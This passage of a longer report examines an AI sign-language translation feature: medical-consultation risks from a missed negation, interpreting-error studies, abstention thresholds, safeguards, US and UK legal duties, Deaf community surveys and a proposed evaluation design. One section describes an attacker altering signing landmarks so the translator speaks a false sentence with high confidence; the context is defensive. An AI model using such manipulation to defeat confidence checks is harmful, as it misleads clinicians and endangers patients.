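Public evidence from outside Google is limited. *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Reddit video in which the text keeps up with a person signing to the phone. The video is some evidence that the feature is fast enough to use, but viewers who don't know ASL can't tell whether the English is right. *Now Toronto* quotes several enthusiastic Reddit users but doesn't identify any of them as Deaf.

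The advisory committee gives Deaf organisations a say in the project, and Google DeepMind credits Deaf experts with work on its data, user studies and impact assessment. But Google founded the committee and co-wrote the impact report, so the report can't replace an independent evaluation. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the committee can delay or stop a release.

Outside evaluations could also become outdated, because the model runs on Google's servers and Google can update it for everyone without changing anything on the phone. An update meant to improve the model could make it worse at recognizing some signs, and test results from September might no longer apply to the system people use in December. Google plans further joint reports for major releases. It should also give each version of the model a visible number and rerun a fixed set of minimal pairs before every update, including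 minor ones.

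## A medical consultation: the cost of a misread sign and when to call an interpreter

Google released SL2T for low-stakes uses, which exclude medical consultations, but a patient or a hurried doctor could still open the keyboard in a clinic. The evidence on what could go wrong concerns human interpreters, video links, spoken-language translation and missing services. Little of it involves automated sign-language recognition, and none involves an attack on an AI system.

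### A sore throat and a holiday photo

In this invented consultation, a Deaf woman with a sore throat visits an evening clinic that has no interpreter on duty. The doctor props up a phone with a sign-translation app that reads its output aloud, and asks whether she has any allergies. She signs, "I can't take penicillin. It made my throat swell." The app misses the negation, a common fault in sign-language translation, and the doctor hears, "I can take penicillin. My throat is swollen." The doctor records that she has no penicillin allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin.

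The same evening, a photo app labels a man's holiday picture of a seal as a dog. A benchmark would count one error for each app.

The man can see the picture and the label together, so he notices the mistake at once. In the clinic, the patient can't hear the app's voice and the doctor can't read the signing, so neither can compare the two. The false sentence also fits a patient with a sore throat, so the doctor has no reason to ask again. If the app showed its English text on the screen, the patient might catch the error, provided she reads English well and the doctor waits for her to finish reading.

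The doctor also takes the app's words to be the patient's own, whereas the photo label is obviously a program's guess. The medical record will show that the patient reported no allergy, with no mention of the app. If she has a reaction and insists that she warned the doctor, her account will conflict with her record.

Other people then rely on the record. A pharmacist who checks the prescription against it will find no conflict, and the next doctor may not ask about penicillin at all. The missing "not" has disabled the checks meant to catch a dangerous prescription, whereas the wrong photo label at worst puts a picture of a seal in the wrong album.

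### What interpreting errors do

Some of the most detailed evidence on medical interpreting comes from spoken Spanish. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a review, describes a 2003 analysis of 13 recorded pediatric encounters in the US. Of the interpreting errors, 63% could have affected the patient's care. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin in her child's ears.

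*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* gives the results of a larger 2012 study of 57 encounters in a children's emergency department. Ad hoc interpreters are people such as relatives or untrained staff, and "false fluency" roughly means using a wrong or non-existent word.

| Share of errors | Professional interpreter | Ad hoc interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
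| Clinically significant | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| False fluency | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

The figures are shares of the errors in each group, so they don't show which group made the fewest errors. Still, an error by an ad hoc interpreter was as likely to matter as one made with no interpreter. Among professionals, the share was 2% for those with more than 100 hours of training and 12% for those with less.

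Clinicians who rely on a patient's relatives to interpret often can't tell how accurate the interpreting is. In *Perceptions of physiotherapists regarding challenges experienced by patients with Deafness*, a physiotherapist whose hospital has no trained sign-language interpreters describes relying on family members without knowing whether they pass on the exact information. A doctor using a translation app would have the same difficulty judging its accuracy.

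*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with human interpreters on 14 passages from doctors' recorded speech, each translated into six spoken languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether any errors were clinically significant. The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of its 84 translations (33.3%), and the interpreters in 4 of theirs (4.8%). For the four less common languages, the app's rate was 42.9%.

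The passages averaged 78.5 words, so the app's error rate per sentence would be lower than its rate per passage. Some errors may have arisen in the translation back into English. The paper gives two different test statistics for the linguistic errors, 19.78 in the abstract and 7.12 in the results, but the gap in clinical errors is wide enough that this hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the study tested only what doctors say to patients. A sign-translation app works mainly in the other direction, and most sign languages have far less training data than even the less common languages in this study.

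### Deaf patients on a video link, or with nobody

Video remote interpreting connects the doctor and patient to a human interpreter on a screen. *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients* (Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a randomised trial with 210 Deaf adults in Bogotá. For 108 of them, a highly accredited interpreter of Colombian Sign Language appeared on a 32-inch screen during a routine check-up. The other 102 used their usual methods, such as lip-reading, written notes or an interpreter they had arranged themselves.

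Afterwards, the patients answered 13 questions about the doctor's communication. Those with video interpreting gave better ratings on four: encouragement to express themselves, thoroughness of the examination, completeness of the information and involvement in decisions. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how easily they understood the doctor or whether the doctor checked their understanding.

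Video interpreting may still have helped with understanding. All 13 estimates favoured it, and the one for clarity is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. But the researchers ran 13 tests, so a few of the four significant results could be due to chance. Only the result for involvement in decisions would pass a strict correction for that. Some patients in the comparison group also had interpreters, which would make the study understate the benefit of video over having no interpreter. Patients rated their own impressions, which can be good even when the doctor has misunderstood something.

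US patients have been less satisfied. Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar (2019), in *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care*, analysed survey data from 2016 to 2018. Of the 555 deaf patients who rated their video interpreting, 59% called its quality unsatisfactory, according to the review *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users*. Equipment and connections may have improved since then, but complaints continue. In April 2026, the US health department announced an agreement with Essentia Health West after a deaf woman alleged that the provider had used faulty video interpreting during an ultrasound and supplied no qualified interpreter while she gave birth.

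Many patients get no interpreter. In September, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital after a complaint that a deaf emergency patient had received neither an interpreter nor any other aid. HHS had also found that a psychiatric hospital in Puerto Rico failed to provide an interpreter for a deaf person's court-ordered evaluation. Cost is one reason. *Combating Medical Violence Against Deaf, DeafBlind, Blind and Partially Sighted Communities* describes research in Ontario in which participants reported that hospitals refused to book interpreters because of the expense.

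Delay can do lasting damage too. Some deafblind patients need a hands-on interpreter, whose signing they follow by touch. In evidence to the UK Parliament, recorded in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Access to British Sign Language* (2025), clinical neuropsychologist Jo Atkinson described a patient who couldn't find one for months and then learned from the doctor that earlier treatment could have helped their eyesight, but it was now too late.

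### A confession without an interpreter

In the early 1990s, Stephen Brodie, a deaf man in Texas, confessed to sexually assaulting a five-year-old girl. According to the Innocence Project's *Fingerprint Could Clear Dallas Man* (2010), Brodie said the confession was false and followed 18 hours of police questioning, about half of it without an interpreter. Carlton's *Deaf Texas inmate says fingerprint proves his innocence* reports that he also admitted to crimes that never happened. He pleaded guilty after learning that the court could admit the confession and that he might face 99 years in prison.

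A fingerprint from the scene matched another man, who had a conviction for sexually assaulting a child. Austin (2010) reported that nobody had told Brodie's lawyers about it. In September 2010, a judge set aside the conviction on grounds of actual innocence (CBS News' *Deaf Man Imprisoned for Child Rape Exonerated* describes the hearing). By then, Brodie had spent at least ten years in prison.

The missing interpreter was only one of several failures. The length of the questioning, the threat of a long sentence and the undisclosed fingerprint also contributed, and nobody can say how much each mattered. All of these failures were human, and they happened long before any machine could translate signing. But the case resembles the invented consultation in two ways, though it was far more serious. The authorities treated a statement as Brodie's own despite the poor communication, and his plea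 and conviction followed from it.

### When to abstain

A translation app can abstain when it's unsure, by giving no answer and asking for repetition, confirmation or a human interpreter. Whether it should depends on what an error would cost and what the handover costs. If p is the probability that the translation is wrong, E the cost of an error and H the cost of a handover, then accepting the translation costs p × E on average. That is the cheaper choice when

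p × E < H, or p < H/E.

The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how far the threshold moves.

| Message | Cost of an error (E) | Cost of a handover (H) | Accept if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee order | $5 | $1, to point at the menu | 20% |
| Appointment time | $100 | $5, to type it instead | 5% |
| Drug allergy | $100,000 | $100, for a video interpreter | 0.1% |

The $100,000 figure is an average over many wrong allergy entries that would do no harm and a few that would kill someone. An app that gets 2% of messages wrong is accurate enough for ordering coffee or making appointments, but its error rate is 20 times too high for recording allergies.

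The rule assumes the interpreter makes no mistakes. If the interpreter gets the message wrong with probability r, the expected loss from a handover is H + rE and the threshold becomes H/E + r. With r at 0.5%, the allergy threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the app still fails to meet.

The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. The clinic pays for the interpreter, but the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. A clinic that expected to bear only $2,000 of the $100,000 would calculate a threshold of 5% and accept the app's translation. Clinics therefore shouldn't set E from their own budgets, and patients should have a say in it.

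The right threshold depends on what the message is about. The app can't reliably determine that from its own translation, which might turn a sentence about an allergy into one about a sore throat. The doctor's question is a better guide because the doctor can check the app's transcription of it. After "Do you have any allergies?", the app should apply the strict threshold to whatever the patient signs next.

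A threshold of 0.1% is very hard to meet. The combination of video and radar still misread 0.2% of single medical signs in Italian Sign Language, and whole sentences are harder. It is also hard to verify that a system meets the threshold. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of translating 3,000 allergy statements without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a tester would need a perfect score on roughly that many to be reasonably confident that the true rate is lower.

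### Why a confidence score isn't enough

An app can estimate p, the probability of error, by subtracting its confidence score from 100%. This estimate is reliable only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers with a score of 95% are right. Developers can check calibration on ordinary signing, but the result may not hold for input that somebody has deliberately altered.

A toy model shows how badly this can go wrong. It chooses between "I can't take penicillin" and "I can take penicillin". If m is its score for the sentence it prefers minus its score for the other, then

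confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

On the unaltered signing, the model scores "can't" above "can" with m = 3. Its confidence is 95.3%, so the estimated risk of error is 4.7%. That is well above 0.1%, so the abstention rule makes the app call an interpreter even though the model recognized the sentence correctly. An attacker then alters the landmarks enough to shift the score difference by 11, so the model scores "can" above "can't" with m = 8. Its confidence is now 99.97% and the estimated risk is 0.03%, so the app speaks the false sentence.

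A real image classifier, attacked in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. It was classifying handwritten digits, but a sign translator also computes its confidence from input the attacker controls. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep adjusting the input until the translator's confidence in the false sentence exceeds it.

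A model's confidence can be misleading even without an attack. In the gloss-based translators that Hamidullah and colleagues tested, confidence identified translations with unsupported words only slightly better than chance.

An attacker could also lower the confidence score so that the app constantly abstains. That is safer for the patient than a false statement, but it wastes time, and irritated staff might switch the check off. A clinic should therefore require facts such as allergies, doses and consent to be confirmed without relying on the recogniser, however high the score.

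### Five safeguards

Structured yes-or-no questions bypass the recogniser. The doctor selects "penicillin" from a list, the app plays a recording of a Deaf signer asking whether it has ever made the patient ill, and the patient answers by tapping a tick or a cross, which altered landmarks can't change. Such recordings are practical to make. For the Bogotá trial, two Deaf translators and one hearing translator put the 13 questions into Colombian Sign Language, and a Deaf signer recorded them for a tablet.

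If the app gets 2% of allergy statements wrong and this check catches 19 out of 20 of those errors, 0.1% of statements will still be wrong, which is the threshold in the table. But patients who don't understand a question may tap "yes" just to move on. The app can then ask the opposite question, such as whether the patient can take penicillin safely, and two "yes" answers would be a reason to call an interpreter. The larger weakness is that a patient may have a problem that the list's makers didn't think to include.

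**Repeating the message back in sign** can cover any subject and doesn't require the patient to hear or read English. But it depends on the quality of the generated signing, and Atkinson told the Women and Equalities Committee in September 2025 that AI signing avatars were not yet good enough to use. The technology may have improved since, but as with SL2T, an error in one direction can cancel an error in the other and make the playback look correct. As a simpler additional check, the doctor can ask, "So penicillin is safe for you?" and wait while the patient reads the caption. In the invented consultation, this would probably have exposed the error if the patient read English comfortably.

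**Showing alternatives** means letting the patient choose from two or three likely translations. This can help when the system misses a negation, because "can" and "can't" may both rank highly. The choices must differ in meaning, since three wordings of the same mistake are no help. An attack could push the correct sentence out of the list, so the patient also needs a "none of these" button. Patients who don't read English well would need signed or illustrated choices.

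Keeping the video could settle a later dispute about whether the patient signed "can't", but it prevents harm only if somebody watches it in time. A remote interpreter could check a ten-second clip of the allergy answer before the doctor prescribes anything, which might be quicker to arrange than interpreting for the whole visit. The clip shows the patient's face and medical details, so the clinic should ask for consent beforehand, explain who can watch the clip and when it will be deleted, and let the patient refuse without losing access to the app.

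**A human interpreter on call** can ask what the patient meant and explain a question the patient didn't understand. Of all the safeguards, this one deals best with unexpected problems. The National Association of the Deaf's *Minimum Standards for Video Remote Interpreting Services in Medical Settings* describes qualified interpreters as often the only effective option for people who mainly sign. The studies of interpreting errors suggest that the interpreter's training matters a great deal, and the complaints about video show that the connection does too. Staff should test the link at the start of the appointment, because if they discover a fault after the app has abstained, the patient has neither the app nor an interpreter.

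These safeguards work best in combination. When an interpreter is available, the clinic should use one for the whole consultation and keep the app for tasks like finding the right waiting room. If the interpreter is delayed, structured questions best protect the facts that are most dangerous to misread, and the other checks can help with the rest of the conversation.

### Legal duties in the United States and Britain

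*Effective communication for individuals with disabilities*, a section of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires health providers that receive federal money to communicate as effectively with disabled patients as with everyone else. If a patient needs an aid such as an interpreter, the provider must supply it promptly, free of charge and in a way that protects the patient's privacy and independence.

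*General* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the Justice Department standards that this section applies. Providers must give "primary consideration" to the type of aid the patient asks for and can't require patients to bring their own interpreter. Video interpreting must be free of lag, with a picture large enough to show the interpreter's face, arms, hands and fingers. A provider can refuse an aid that would cause an undue burden, but must justify the refusal and still do what it can to communicate.

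A sign-translation app could arguably count as an aid, because the list in eCFR's *Definitions* includes "other effective methods". It would not count as a qualified interpreter, who must work "without changes, omissions, or additions" and follow professional ethics. A clinic would struggle to argue that an app known to drop negations was as effective as speech for taking an allergy history, especially if the patient had asked for an interpreter.

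The rule on machine translation is less clear for signing. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. But the regulations define machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio, and don't mention video or signing. They also require qualified interpreters for patients with limited English to know two spoken languages. A Deaf signer who reads little English could still fit the definition of a patient with limited English, so it is unclear whether the review rule covers sign-to-text apps.

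The rule would be hard to follow in a live conversation, because anyone who checked every signed sentence before the doctor heard it would be doing an interpreter's job. A clinic could sensibly apply the rule to the most important statements and keep them out of the permanent record until a qualified person has confirmed them.

These duties were still in force in mid-2026. At the end of August, the US government and three states proposed a settlement that would remove community integration provisions from related disability regulations. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) explains that the settlement would leave the rest of the 2024 rule in place.

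The British Sign Language Act 2022 recognises the language, but an MP at the Women and Equalities Committee's hearing said it gives Deaf signers no additional rights. Atkinson explained that the Act works alongside the Equality Act and an accessible information standard for health and social care, and that all three are weakly enforced. Deaf people also can't make complaints in British Sign Language.

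Rebecca Mansell, chief executive of the British Deaf Association, told the same hearing that she has to wait two weeks for an interpreter even when she needs an urgent appointment. Deaf people can call the emergency services through an interpreter, but that help ends when the ambulance arrives. Scotland has a relay service that runs day and night. The US regulations are more detailed, but the HHS cases show that American patients can also have a right to an interpreter and still not get one.

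### When no interpreter can come

Many Deaf people have to choose between an imperfect tool and nothing. Rivas Velarde and colleagues describe severe shortages of interpreters even in rich countries, and report that 80% of Deaf people live in low- and middle-income ones. *In search of universal health coverage* quotes a student in Ghana who wrote notes to doctors because there were no interpreters, and saw that the doctors were "just guessing". An app that is right 98% of the time could be much better than relying on such notes.

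The abstention rule supports this argument because H includes the harm of waiting. If a patient has chest pain and finding an interpreter would take hours, the delay might cost $10,000 on average instead of $100. With E still at $100,000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%, so an app with a 2% error rate becomes acceptable. A translation can therefore be worth using at three in the morning when no interpreter is available, even if it would be too risky at noon when one is available by video.

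However, a doctor who is guessing usually knows it. With no information about allergies, the doctor in the invented consultation could have looked for a medical bracelet, checked older records or chosen an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. The false sentence gave them a reason not to. An imperfect tool is better than none only if its users stay cautious, and fluent English output makes that harder.

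The tool could also make interpreters scarcer, because a hospital that already refuses to book them over cost might treat an app as a cheap replacement. Atkinson told MPs that governments must not introduce AI just to cut costs, and that Deaf people must be free to refuse it. Staff should therefore try to reach an interpreter every time and record the attempt before they rely on an app.

The US rules for spoken-language interpreting are a useful model for emergencies. When someone is in immediate danger and no qualified interpreter is available, an unqualified adult may interpret temporarily, but the qualified interpreter who arrives later must confirm or add to what the patient and staff told each other. The corresponding Justice Department exception for disabled patients doesn't require this confirmation.

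Clinics could treat an app the same way. The doctor would use it to ask about the sore throat, enter the penicillin answer as "unconfirmed, from translation app", and avoid penicillin if a suitable alternative existed. When an interpreter became available, the doctor would ask the patient about allergies again through the interpreter, without first showing her the app's answer. Until then, the pharmacist would see that nobody had verified the entry.

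## Deaf users as evaluators and the conditions their organisations set

Deaf signers bear much of the harm when an app misreads them, and many can spot mistakes that a hearing developer would miss. Most of the research on their views covers their opinions of sign-language technology, not whether they notice its errors. All the evidence in this section concerns signing, but none of the studies tested an attack.

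### Two surveys of what signers want

In *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, Tran, Ladner and Bragg (2023) surveyed 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States. The questions appeared in written English and ASL video, and a short quiz checked that participants knew ASL. No general-purpose translator worked well enough to use at the time, so participants were judging a hypothetical tool.

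They were most willing to use automatic translation when going into a business, followed by self-service kiosks and informal educational activities. They were least willing to use it for mental health care, education and formal personal events. Opinion on medical settings was split, with most people choosing either the lowest or the highest of five ratings. An average would hide this split, because if half the group chose 1 and half chose 5, the average would be 3, which suggests a mild interest that nobody expressed.

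Interpreter shortages may explain part of the split. Medical settings were also the most common places where people had wanted an interpreter and couldn't get one, so some participants may have compared the app with an interpreter and others with no help at all.

Participants considered accuracy about as important for automatic translation as for a human interpreter. On a five-point scale, they rated its importance in medical settings at 4.9 for automatic translation and 5.0 for an interpreter. For kiosks, both ratings were 3.6. These ratings support limiting a weak system to low-stakes uses, as Google does with SL2T.

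Tran and colleagues also gave participants a list of 41 possible concerns. The two most often chosen, each by 29 of the 32 participants, were hearing people profiting from ASL and systems missing its grammar. Twenty-eight worried that automatic translation might weaken their legal right to other kinds of help, and 26 that it would work worse for some users than for others. The tests on eyebrows, negation and new signers described earlier suggest that the worries about grammar and unequal performance were justified. The list covered eight topics, including data privacy but not deliberate attack.

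The survey also gives some idea of which devices people would accept. A phone app appealed to 29 participants, but only six were comfortable with signing gloves.

In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) tried to reach signers around the world. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups and promised to donate $5 to the World Federation of the Deaf for each of the first 1,000 responses. They received 42 responses. The form was available in ten written languages but no sign language, so it probably missed many people who find reading difficult.

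The researchers, all of whom are hearing, asked whether anyone should develop sign-language technologies at all.

| Respondents | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 8 | 1 | 0 |

People who chose "other" often attached conditions. One would say yes if Deaf researchers took part at each step. Another thought such systems were coming anyway and that the real issue was who would lead the work.

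Among the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 64% answered yes. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%, and this sample was far from random. The result is good evidence that support often comes with conditions, but not of how common that support is.

Comparisons between smaller groups are weaker still. Atwell and colleagues suggest that people who see deafness as a cultural identity may be more sceptical than those who see it as a disability. Support was 76.9% in the first group and 100% in the second, but the second apparently consisted of two people. Among the 26 respondents who saw deafness as both, support was 61.5%, lower than in either group.

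Many respondents based their views on other technology. One had never used a sign-language system but distrusted them all because automatic captions were so inaccurate. Another described a friend with cancer who had to watch a remote interpreter on a screen while in extreme pain. These experiences are good reasons for caution, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often a particular recogniser fails. Another respondent feared that hearing people would stop making an effort, thinking "there's an app for that".

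Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* reports on the same 42 responses, so it shouldn't count as a second survey. It adds comments from Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a Deaf lecturer who had no part in the research. She is "cautiously optimistic" about technology that Deaf people make or help make, but wants human interpreters in medical and legal settings. Malihe Alikhani, one of the researchers, wants the community to decide what counts as success. In a robustness test, that would mean letting signers choose which errors are serious and how many are acceptable.

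### Planning a system with signers

Developers and signers may have different priorities before development begins. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners and 10 ASL signers. Nine of the signers prioritised real-time translation from signing into speech. Sign-language understanding was the most popular topic among practitioners, at 57%, but only one signer chose it. Data availability strongly influenced what practitioners worked on, while signers cared more about the effect on society and the involvement of Deaf advocates.

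Sixty per cent of the practitioners wrongly believed that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. This matters for safety because a developer who believes it will probably overestimate how many errors users will catch in an English preview.

The researchers then held eight co-design sessions, each with one ASL expert and one machine-learning expert. Together, the pairs wrote 150 questions for future projects to answer. On data collection, the ASL experts asked "Who should we recruit?" and the machine-learning experts asked "What are our resources?" A team that starts with the ASL experts' question is more likely to notice that its videos contain no older or left-handed people.

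Ten signers are too few for precise percentages, since each one counts for ten percentage points. The sessions are more useful for finding things to test. For example, a signer might ask who gets blamed when the app's English is rude, and the team could then check whether a hearing reader attributes the rudeness to the signer or the app. The project also has to pay for good interpreting at its meetings, because the signers named communication as their biggest barrier to working with hearing people.

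### What the organisations ask for

Four reports and papers from 2024 and 2025 set conditions for sign-language AI. They come from different kinds of organisation and use different kinds of evidence.

The American one is *Deaf-Safe AI* (2024), also known as the #DeafSafeAI report, by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting. The group's press release, *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, describes it both as the results of a survey of people who use ASL interpreters and as a qualitative study. The second description is more accurate. In *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), 3Play Media's transcript of a panel discussion, group member Jeff Shaul explains that the group looked for themes in three online discussions, and that the results don't represent the whole signing community. The confusion may come from a separate survey of perceptions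 listed by the group's partner, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2024). The Advisory Group's slides for the panel summarise its demands.

Venade (2025) drew up an ethical framework and a declaration of principles for the European Union of the Deaf in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. The British Deaf Association (2025) is neither for nor against AI in British Sign Language (BSL) in principle in its discussion paper, which consists largely of questions. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) wrote *BSL Is Not for Sale* for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. The centre isn't a Deaf organisation, but the chair of the British Deaf Association and the president of the World Federation of the Deaf signed the foreword.

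| Source | Acceptable uses | Deaf leadership | Consent | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting | Individuals keep authority over their own choices | Deaf decision-makers at every step of design | Informed consent | Checklists for buyers, published later by its successor |
| Venade | AI may add to human interpreting but not replace it | Deaf professionals lead development | Consent that people can withdraw, renewed for each new purpose | Warns against AI as a cheap substitute |
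| British Deaf Association | Undecided: asks which uses suit AI and who decides | Deaf signers as primary decision-makers | Full, informed consent | Asks whether government buyers get good advice |
| Hickman and colleagues | Safer where someone can check the output before release | Deaf authority over purchases, with a mostly Deaf oversight body | Disclosure of training data, with checks on consent | Detailed rules, including a right to recommend no AI |

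Venade says nobody may impose AI as a substitute for a professional interpreter, particularly in education, justice, health, politics and employment. This does not ban AI in those fields. A Deaf employee could choose to chat with a colleague through an app, but an employer couldn't cancel the interpreter for a disciplinary hearing and offer the app instead.

The British Deaf Association and Hickman and colleagues put more weight on whether anyone can check the output in time. Both distinguish translation, which a person can correct before release, from interpreting, which happens live. The association says automatic translation into BSL appears to work on train-station displays, where the range of messages is narrow. Under this distinction, SL2T is translating when the signer previews a text message, and interpreting when its words appear on a phone's outer screen as the person signs.

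A safe policy probably needs to consider both the setting and the checking. A rule based only on the setting would miss dangers in casual conversation, such as the food allergies that Hickman and colleagues also mention, while one based only on checking would allow a carefully reviewed app into a courtroom.

These three proposals would all have Deaf people do more than test a finished product, but they differ in how much power Deaf people would have. Venade proposes a framework in which developers collaborate with Deaf communities. The declaration in the same volume goes further, requiring Deaf professionals to lead development directly. The British Deaf Association wants Deaf people in leading professional roles, from design to evaluation.

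Hickman and colleagues are unclear about how much power Deaf representatives should have to stop a purchase. They say that representatives must have genuine authority to halt a project, but they also describe a right to recommend against AI, which public bodies could reject if they explained why. A right to recommend is not a veto, so the contract should state which applies. Hickman and colleagues also warn that an advisory board alone is no substitute for wider involvement, which is a reason not to treat Google's committee for SL2T as sufficient.

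Venade's consent rules are the strictest. Signers must know what their recordings are for, agree again to any new purpose, receive fair pay and be able to withdraw. But deleting a video doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it, and Venade asks for deletion or anonymisation only where it is technically feasible. Developers should explain these limits to signers before recording them.

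Venade also says that developers must never train sign-language AI on footage of interpreters, including interpreted news broadcasts. That would rule out PHOENIX14T, the collection of German weather forecasts used in many of the experiments described earlier. Hickman and colleagues caution that interpreters often sign more deliberately and explicitly than people do in everyday conversation, and they ask suppliers to disclose their sources so that buyers can judge whether the data suit the intended use.

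A complete ban could hurt small sign languages, because interpreted broadcasts may make up much of their available video. Disclosure is more flexible, but it works only if the buyer has someone qualified to judge the data and is willing to reject the product. Either approach would give developers better records of where each clip came from, making poisoned data easier to trace.

Hickman and colleagues want public bodies to involve Deaf experts before deciding to buy anything, pay them professional rates and assess human services as an alternative. They also want organisations that use BSL systems to publish yearly performance reports in BSL. The British Deaf Association asks who is liable for a mistranslation, which procurement contracts need to specify.

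In the United States, the Advisory Group became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET, 2024). The coalition and the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) released checklists to help organisations decide when to use AI and when to keep a human interpreter. According to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*, the checklists are meant for vendors as well as buyers.

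Hickman and colleagues warn that financial ties to suppliers can compromise the independence of community organisations. Signly, a company whose technology assists human translators, supported Venade's work, and its staff reviewed drafts of the Hickman report. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but a public body should ask its Deaf advisers about any ties to suppliers before relying on their advice.

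Deliberate attacks get little attention in these documents. The British Deaf Association endorses a European principle that outsiders shouldn't be able to compromise an AI system easily, but it doesn't propose a test. Such a test would fit naturally in Hickman and colleagues' impact assessments.

### A test with deliberate mistakes

Hickman and colleagues describe a company that demonstrated sign-language AI to government ministers and major Deaf organisations, although the output didn't meet basic standards of communication. They warn that a system can seem to work to viewers who don't know BSL. A useful test therefore needs both a Deaf signer and a hearing partner who can't sign, because each can notice things the other would miss.

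The test proposed here has two parts. In the first, the pairs use the real product to find out which errors it makes and for whom. In the second, the evaluator deliberately inserts errors and watches what people do about them.

Recruitment should begin with the people a convenience sample would miss. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 26 of the 32 participants rated their ASL at the highest level, so it gives little evidence about people who learned ASL late. The evaluator should recruit across dialects, ages and levels of English, and measure reading ability with a short test instead of inferring it from education. The sample should also include signers with facial differences, because the British Deaf Association asks whether a system trained on typical faces could read their facial grammar.

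Signers who know a dialect can also suggest errors to test for that outsiders wouldn't think of. In certain dialects of Black American Sign Language, for example, puffed cheeks turn the sign for "lawyer" into "crazy", according to Northeastern University. A test written by people who don't know this variant would probably leave it out.

Each pair then carries out everyday tasks that neither person can finish alone. For instance, the signer has a calendar and a list of repairs, while the partner plays a plumber with a different calendar. They have to agree on a time, an address and what needs fixing. The signer gets all instructions in sign language. The facts are invented, so a mistake can't hurt anyone.

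For the second part, an interpreter in another room watches the signer and types an accurate translation, which appears in the app as if the software had produced it. This largely removes the software's errors. When the signer conveys one of the facts on the list, the evaluator can swap the correct sentence for a prepared false one. For example, "I can't come at seven" becomes "I can come at seven", or the street name changes by one letter. Other swaps should produce obvious nonsense for comparison, and a few extra sentences should appear while the signer is sitting still.

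Participants should know beforehand that some mistakes will be deliberate, but not when to expect them. The warning will make people more alert than in ordinary use, so the results will probably be too optimistic. Keeping errors rare, at perhaps one in 15 turns, should reduce this effect. At the end, the evaluator shows both people every false sentence, so that neither leaves with a wrong impression of what the other said.

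The same test can compare safeguards. The system could show the English to the signer first in half the conversations and to both people at once in the other half. If signers who read English slowly catch few extra errors with the preview, the developer needs another safeguard for them.

### Measuring who notices and what happens next

After each task, the evaluator asks both people separately what they agreed on. If the signer says Tuesday and the partner says Thursday, both missed an error. Video of the conversation, recorded with consent, shows who noticed the other errors and what they did next. They might repeat the sentence, fingerspell a word, type it, point at the calendar or give up.

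Suppose the evaluator inserts 100 errors of each of three kinds, with these invented results.

| Inserted error | Someone noticed | The pair corrected it | Still wrong at the end | Typical time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 95 | 90 | 10 | 8 seconds |
| Lost "not" | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 seconds |
| Wrong surname | 45 | 40 | 60 | 25 seconds |

The table separates noticing an error from correcting it. Ten of the 60 people who spotted a lost "not" still failed to fix it, so a better way to make corrections would help even if the recogniser stayed the same.

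Counting only the errors people catch would reward excessive suspicion, since someone who questions every sentence catches everything. The evaluator therefore also has to count false alarms, in which people question a correct sentence. A standard measure from psychology combines the two:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of errors questioned) − Φ⁻¹(share of correct sentences questioned),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to standard deviations used earlier. One signer questions 80% of the errors and 40% of the correct sentences, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Another questions 60% of the errors but only 5% of the correct sentences, for a d′ of about 1.9. The second signer is better at telling errors from correct text, though more errors get through. The first might need clearer text, while the second might need a prompt to check names and negations.

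Effort and trust need their own measures. To measure effort, the evaluator can ask participants how tiring the conversation was and compare how long it took with the time the same task takes through a human interpreter. To measure trust, the evaluator can let participants choose between using the app, typing or waiting ten minutes for an interpreter before a final, more serious task. This choice is better evidence of trust than a self-reported rating. Ideally, trust falls after a conversation with many errors and recovers after an accurate one. If it stays high even after many errors, people are relying on the app too much.

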